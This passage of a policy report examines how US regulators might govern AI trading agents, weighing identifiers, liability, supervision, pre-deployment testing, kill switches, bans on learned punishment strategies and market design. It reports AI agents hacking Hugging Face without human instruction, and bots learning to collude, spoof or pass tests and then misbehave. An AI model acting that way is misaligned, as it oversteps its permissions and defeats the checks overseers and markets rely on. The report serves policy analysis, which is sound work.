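House Democrats had put similar questions to SEC chairman Paul Atkins in a letter four months earlier. Foster and Sherman (2026), senior members of the House Financial Services Committee, together with five colleagues, asked when an agent or its developer would have to register and what liability developers bear. They also asked whether brokers keep all their usual duties when customers bring their own agents, whether the SEC had required order limits or transaction logs, and whether it needed new powers from Congress. Robinhood had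 opened its app to agents less than a month before the letter, telling customers that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents they connect (WSB-TV's *Is agentic trading safe?*).

The letter asked for answers by 31 July. A blogger could find no public reply by 13 August (elmerdata.ai, 2026, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*). In October, the director of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). The same week, the SEC's examiners said they would check whether firms' use of AI fits their existing duties, including supervision (National Law Review, *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*).

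On 3 December 2026, the CFTC proposed rules titled "Regulation Customer Protection & Identification". Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026) describes them as protection for retail traders in commodity derivatives and does not mention agents. Rules for derivatives markets would not normally cover a bot that trades ETH itself in an open pool.

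### Seven possible rules

*Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) describes a letter that sought clarity on the legal responsibilities of brokers, developers and "AI agents themselves". But a fine can't deter software, so a useful rule has to put the duty on a person or company.

The table compares seven possible rules in four cases. In the first, a deployer codes a bot to rig a pool's price just before a contract uses that price to set its payout. In the second, bots have learned to hold back because they punish each other, and in the third, because they over-pruned. In the fourth, the deployer of any of these bots is unknown or abroad.

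| Rule | Coded scheme | Price-trigger collusion | Over-pruning | Deployer unknown or abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Lead to the owner | Show whether the bots are rivals | Show whether the bots are rivals | Work where a venue can refuse entry |
| Liability without intent | Adds little, because the code shows intent | Needs a legal definition of the harm | Penalises an honest mistake | Hard to collect |
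| Duty to supervise | Reaches firms that ignore warnings | Only if firms must look for it | Only if firms must look for it | Reaches the broker, if there is one |
| Testing before deployment | The deployer can hide the scheme | Can reveal punishment | Can reveal the mistake | Easy to avoid |
| Limits and kill switches | Cap the damage | No help, and may make it worse | No help | Work if the venue applies them |
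| Banned algorithm properties | Only if the ban covers the scheme | The best fit | Miss it | Hard to enforce |
| Market design | Can make the scheme unprofitable | Little help without hiding prices | Little help | Applies to everyone |

### Naming the deployer

Regulators already use identifiers for some traders. Since 2011, the SEC has required anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day to register as a large trader and receive a number, which brokers attach to their records. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange requires orders to carry an identifier for the person or team operating a trading system. An agent identifier could work the same way, with the deployer giving a legal name and a broker or venue recording it. The identifier could also include the supplier and version of the language model, which would help explain cases where hundreds of agents make the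 same trade.

The tokenised-share venues that the SEC exempted in September 2026 must already restrict access to approved participants, as Mondaq's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* explains, so the SEC could start by requiring them to ask who deployed each agent. The CFTC could ask futures exchanges and brokers to do the same. But only Congress can require every crypto exchange to register, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Proposes Federal Regulatory Framework for Leveraged Retail Crypto Trading*.

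An open pool has nobody to check whether traders are approved. Programmers could write a smart contract that accepts only approved addresses, but someone else could publish a copy without that restriction. A deployer could also lend an approved address to a stranger.

Publicly searchable agent identifiers might help bots collude, because a cartel member could no longer hide its cheating behind a new address. Regulators could avoid this by keeping the link between addresses and deployers confidential.

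### Liability without proof of intent

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without human instruction. The attack led Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, to ask whether anything could replace proof of intent when no person is behind a financial crime. Two possibilities are strict liability, under which deployers pay for harm their agents cause even if they were careful, and negligence, under which they pay only if they were careless.

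The agencies have limited power to make either change themselves. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that section 10(b), the main ban on securities fraud, does not cover negligence. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), it held that parts of another statute do cover negligence, but those parts apply to people who offer or sell securities and still involve something misleading. The CFTC's fraud rule uses the same wording as section 10(b). Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to create liability for genuine orders that are merely too small.

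Penalties would also have to be large enough to make collusion unprofitable. In the token example, each bot gains $2,000 per trade by colluding. If regulators catch one such trade in ten, taking back the $2,000 costs the deployer $200 per trade on average and leaves $1,800. The penalty would have to exceed $20,000 per detected trade to remove the profit.

Strict liability suits some kinds of conduct better than others. Holding a deployer liable when its bot learns to spoof seems reasonable, because the deployer can check whether the bot's large orders ever fill. Checking whether an order of 3,000 tokens is too small is much harder, because the answer depends on how many rivals have the same information.

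A penalty would also add little incentive to correct over-pruning, because the deployer is already giving up profit by placing small orders. A firm that has not noticed the lost profit may also miss the risk of a fine.

### Supervision and the Market Access Rule

A failure to supervise is easier to prove than manipulation because it concerns what a firm did to control its software. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, is the clearest example. Before then, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to exchanges. The rule requires brokers to run automatic checks that block orders above set financial limits and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. Brokers must control these checks themselves and review them regularly.

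The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital. In August 2012, the firm's software sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, and in 2013 it paid a $12 million penalty for inadequate controls. The SEC did not have to show that anyone at Knight wanted the software to behave this way.

The SEC could use the same approach to answer one of Foster and Sherman's questions, by stating that a broker's duties don't change when a customer connects an outside agent, whatever the customer agreement says. It could also require brokers to log each agent's orders and investigate agents whose large orders almost never fill, which would make learned spoofing easier to detect.

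The Market Access Rule targets orders that are too large or mistaken, rather than collusion. A broker sees its own customers' orders and would rarely know that a customer's bot and a rival's bot at another firm were both holding back. Supervision would help more if the deployer also had to keep records of the bot's estimates of what other orders would have earned, or of a language-model agent's written reasoning. Those records could show investigators why the bot placed small orders, though written reasoning is not always reliable.

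### Regulation AT and testing before deployment

In November 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have put such duties on trading firms directly. Firms that used algorithms and had direct access to futures exchanges would have had to register, test their software before using it, monitor it while it ran, limit the size and frequency of orders, and be able to cancel all open orders at once.

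They would also have had to keep their source code available for inspection by the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that the code contained their most valuable secrets. In 2016, the CFTC proposed requiring its commissioners to approve any request for the code. It also proposed limiting the rule to firms trading an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day, which reduced the estimated number of firms covered from about 420 to about 120. The agency still withdrew the plan in 2020 and replaced it with the Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which leave futures exchanges to decide what their traders must do.

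Regulation AT's tests were meant to catch malfunctions, but a bot may collude without malfunctioning, so detecting collusion would require different tests. The tester could look for punishment with a forced-cheating test like Tran and Yu's. To check for over-pruning, the tester could make the bot place larger orders many times in a simulated market and compare the resulting profits with the bot's estimates.

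A bot could pass these tests and still collude later. If it keeps learning, it changes after every trade, and a company that hosts a language model may update it without telling the deployer. The test result may also depend on which bot it trades against, since a bot can cooperate with copies of itself but not with other bots. Testing by the agent's supplier would at least cover cases where thousands of customers use the same agent.

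The law would also have to specify what happens when a bot fails a test. Under current law, a deployer can probably keep using a bot that only holds back, so a testing rule would accomplish little unless it also required the deployer to fix the bot.

### Limits and kill switches

Some firms already limit what agents can do. Coinbase lets users cap the size of each trade and total spending, and the brokerage Public requires customers to approve an agent before it starts trading, as WSB-TV reports. Firms can also put controls outside the language model, like the automatic halts and loss limits that prevented crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulations. Yet none of the 15 academic designs they reviewed described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model. They also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for AI models.

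These controls protect customers and markets against runaway trading. They don't stop collusion, and an order limit can produce the same result as a cartel. Suppose a regulator caps each bot in the token example at 3,500 tokens. Each would earn more by buying more, so both buy up to the cap. The price rises by $7 instead of $8, and each bot earns $17,500 instead of the $16,000 it would earn under competition. A cap of 3,000 would give them the full cartel profit and prevent either from cheating. Regulators should therefore set limits well above the orders that competing traders would place.

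On a decentralised exchange, a developer who keeps a kill switch can pause the smart contract. That gives the developer some control, which is one of the main reasons a regulator might treat them as an operator. Developers could give up the switch to avoid registration, leaving no one able to stop a rogue bot. The agencies could prevent this by stating that an emergency power to halt trading doesn't by itself make someone an exchange.

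### Banning punishment

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms with certain properties instead of looking for an agreement. Investigators can examine or test a program, which they can't do with a strategy in a human manager's head. Harrington suggested finding the properties to ban by letting programs learn in simulated markets and comparing those that colluded with those that competed. Researchers would then test how banning a property affected prices.

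For trading bots, the obvious candidate for a ban is punishment, in which a bot trades at a loss to itself after a rival has traded too much. A ban would directly target price-trigger collusion, but it would have to allow ordinary reactions to past prices, which contain news that competitive traders have good reasons to respond to. Forbidding bots to remember past prices would be simpler, but it would also disable many ordinary strategies and ways of controlling risk.

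A ban on punishment would miss over-pruning bots, as well as agents like the pair in Tran and Yu's experiments that kept prices high without punishing anyone.

The CFTC may already have some authority here. Since 2010, the Commodity Exchange Act has allowed it to ban any "trading practice that is disruptive of fair and equitable trading", and it could argue that punishing a rival is such a practice. No court appears to have tested this argument, and courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement. But in a 1984 case about parallel pricing, a federal appeals court required the FTC to show an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. A bot's deployer could usually cite caution about moving the price as a legitimate reason.

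### Changing the market instead

Market design can affect every bot, including those with unknown owners. A good first target is contracts whose payout depends on a pool's price. In the earlier example, a trader gained $205,000 on such a contract by briefly moving the pool's price. If the contract had used the average price over 100 blocks and the trader had moved the price in only one of them, the gain would have been $2,050. To gain more, the trader would have had to keep the price high for more blocks while others sold. The CFTC already requires futures exchanges to list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate, but no one has that duty for a contract published anonymously.

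Batch auctions deal with a different problem. A venue collects orders for a short time and fills them all at one price, so a bot gains nothing by trading just ahead of someone else. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed them for stock exchanges in 2015. The bot in the earlier sandwich made 950 USDC. If its purchase and the victim's were in the same batch, both would pay 2,200 USDC per ETH, and the bot would have to wait for the next batch to sell. It would make about 476 USDC if it sold alone. If other traders also sold, bringing the pool back to where it started, everyone would sell at 2,200 and the bot would break even.

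Batching could also give bots a new reason to limit their trades. In the example of a pool that still offered ETH at around $2,000 when it was worth $2,205 elsewhere, the first bot to arrive could take the whole $500 profit. In a batch, two competing bots would each spend about 6,760 USDC and earn $221. If both spent only 5,000 USDC, each would earn $250.

A blockchain could also keep pending orders encrypted until it had fixed their place in a block, so that sandwich bots could no longer find victims in the mempool. Informed bots could still collude by trading less aggressively, because they don't need to see each other's pending orders to do so. Hiding completed trades too would end price-trigger collusion, but ordinary traders also need to see prices. Making prices noisier would weaken the bots' punishment of rivals that trade more aggressively, but it could also increase over-pruning,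 in which bots abandon good strategies after a few unlucky losses.

### Cost, flight and free speech

The heads of the SEC and the CFTC are both wary of new rules. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) spoke of "piling costs and uncertainty" and praised the SEC's flexibility towards electronic trading systems in the late 1990s. Selig said at his confirmation hearing that he favoured "the minimum effective dose of regulation" (Mondaq's *Michael Selig Confirmed As CFTC Chairman*).

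Cost is a serious objection to rules that cover every deployer. Someone with $500 in an agent account can't afford a test that costs thousands, and probably wouldn't know what to do with the results. Regulators could reduce the burden by making the agent's supplier or the broker responsible for small accounts and reserving direct duties for large traders, as Regulation AT eventually would have done. On a blockchain, a large trader could stay below the threshold by splitting its trades among many addresses, so this approach would work only with reliable identifiers.

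Selig also warned at that hearing that zealous enforcement can "drive businesses offshore". A software developer can move more easily than a stock exchange, and a bot can trade in an open pool from anywhere. But firms that want US customers or access to US-listed shares have less reason to leave. Moving to the European Union wouldn't help much, because since 2018 its rules have required investment firms to test their trading algorithms and be able to cancel all their orders in an emergency.

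Some developers would argue that requiring them to register violates their right to free speech, because code is a form of expression. Two cases show where courts might draw the line. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), a federal judge held that the CFTC could not require people to register merely for publishing general trading advice, including in software. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court allowed the CFTC to require registration from sellers of a program that told customers when to buy and sell, and that they were meant to follow mechanically. Publishing an agent's source code is closer to *Taucher*, while running an agent that places customers' orders is closer to *Vartuli*, since the customer doesn't have to read the advice.

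The lack of evidence outside simulations weakens the case for some rules more than others. Knight's losses and Coscia's fake orders happened in real markets, so the case for order checks and supervision doesn't depend on simulations. Researchers have yet to confirm a case of trading bots teaching themselves to collude on a real blockchain, so it is too early to ban particular learning methods or impose strict liability for small orders. But if regulators never require identifiers or records of how bots decide, they may be unable to tell whether such collusion is rare or just hard to detect.
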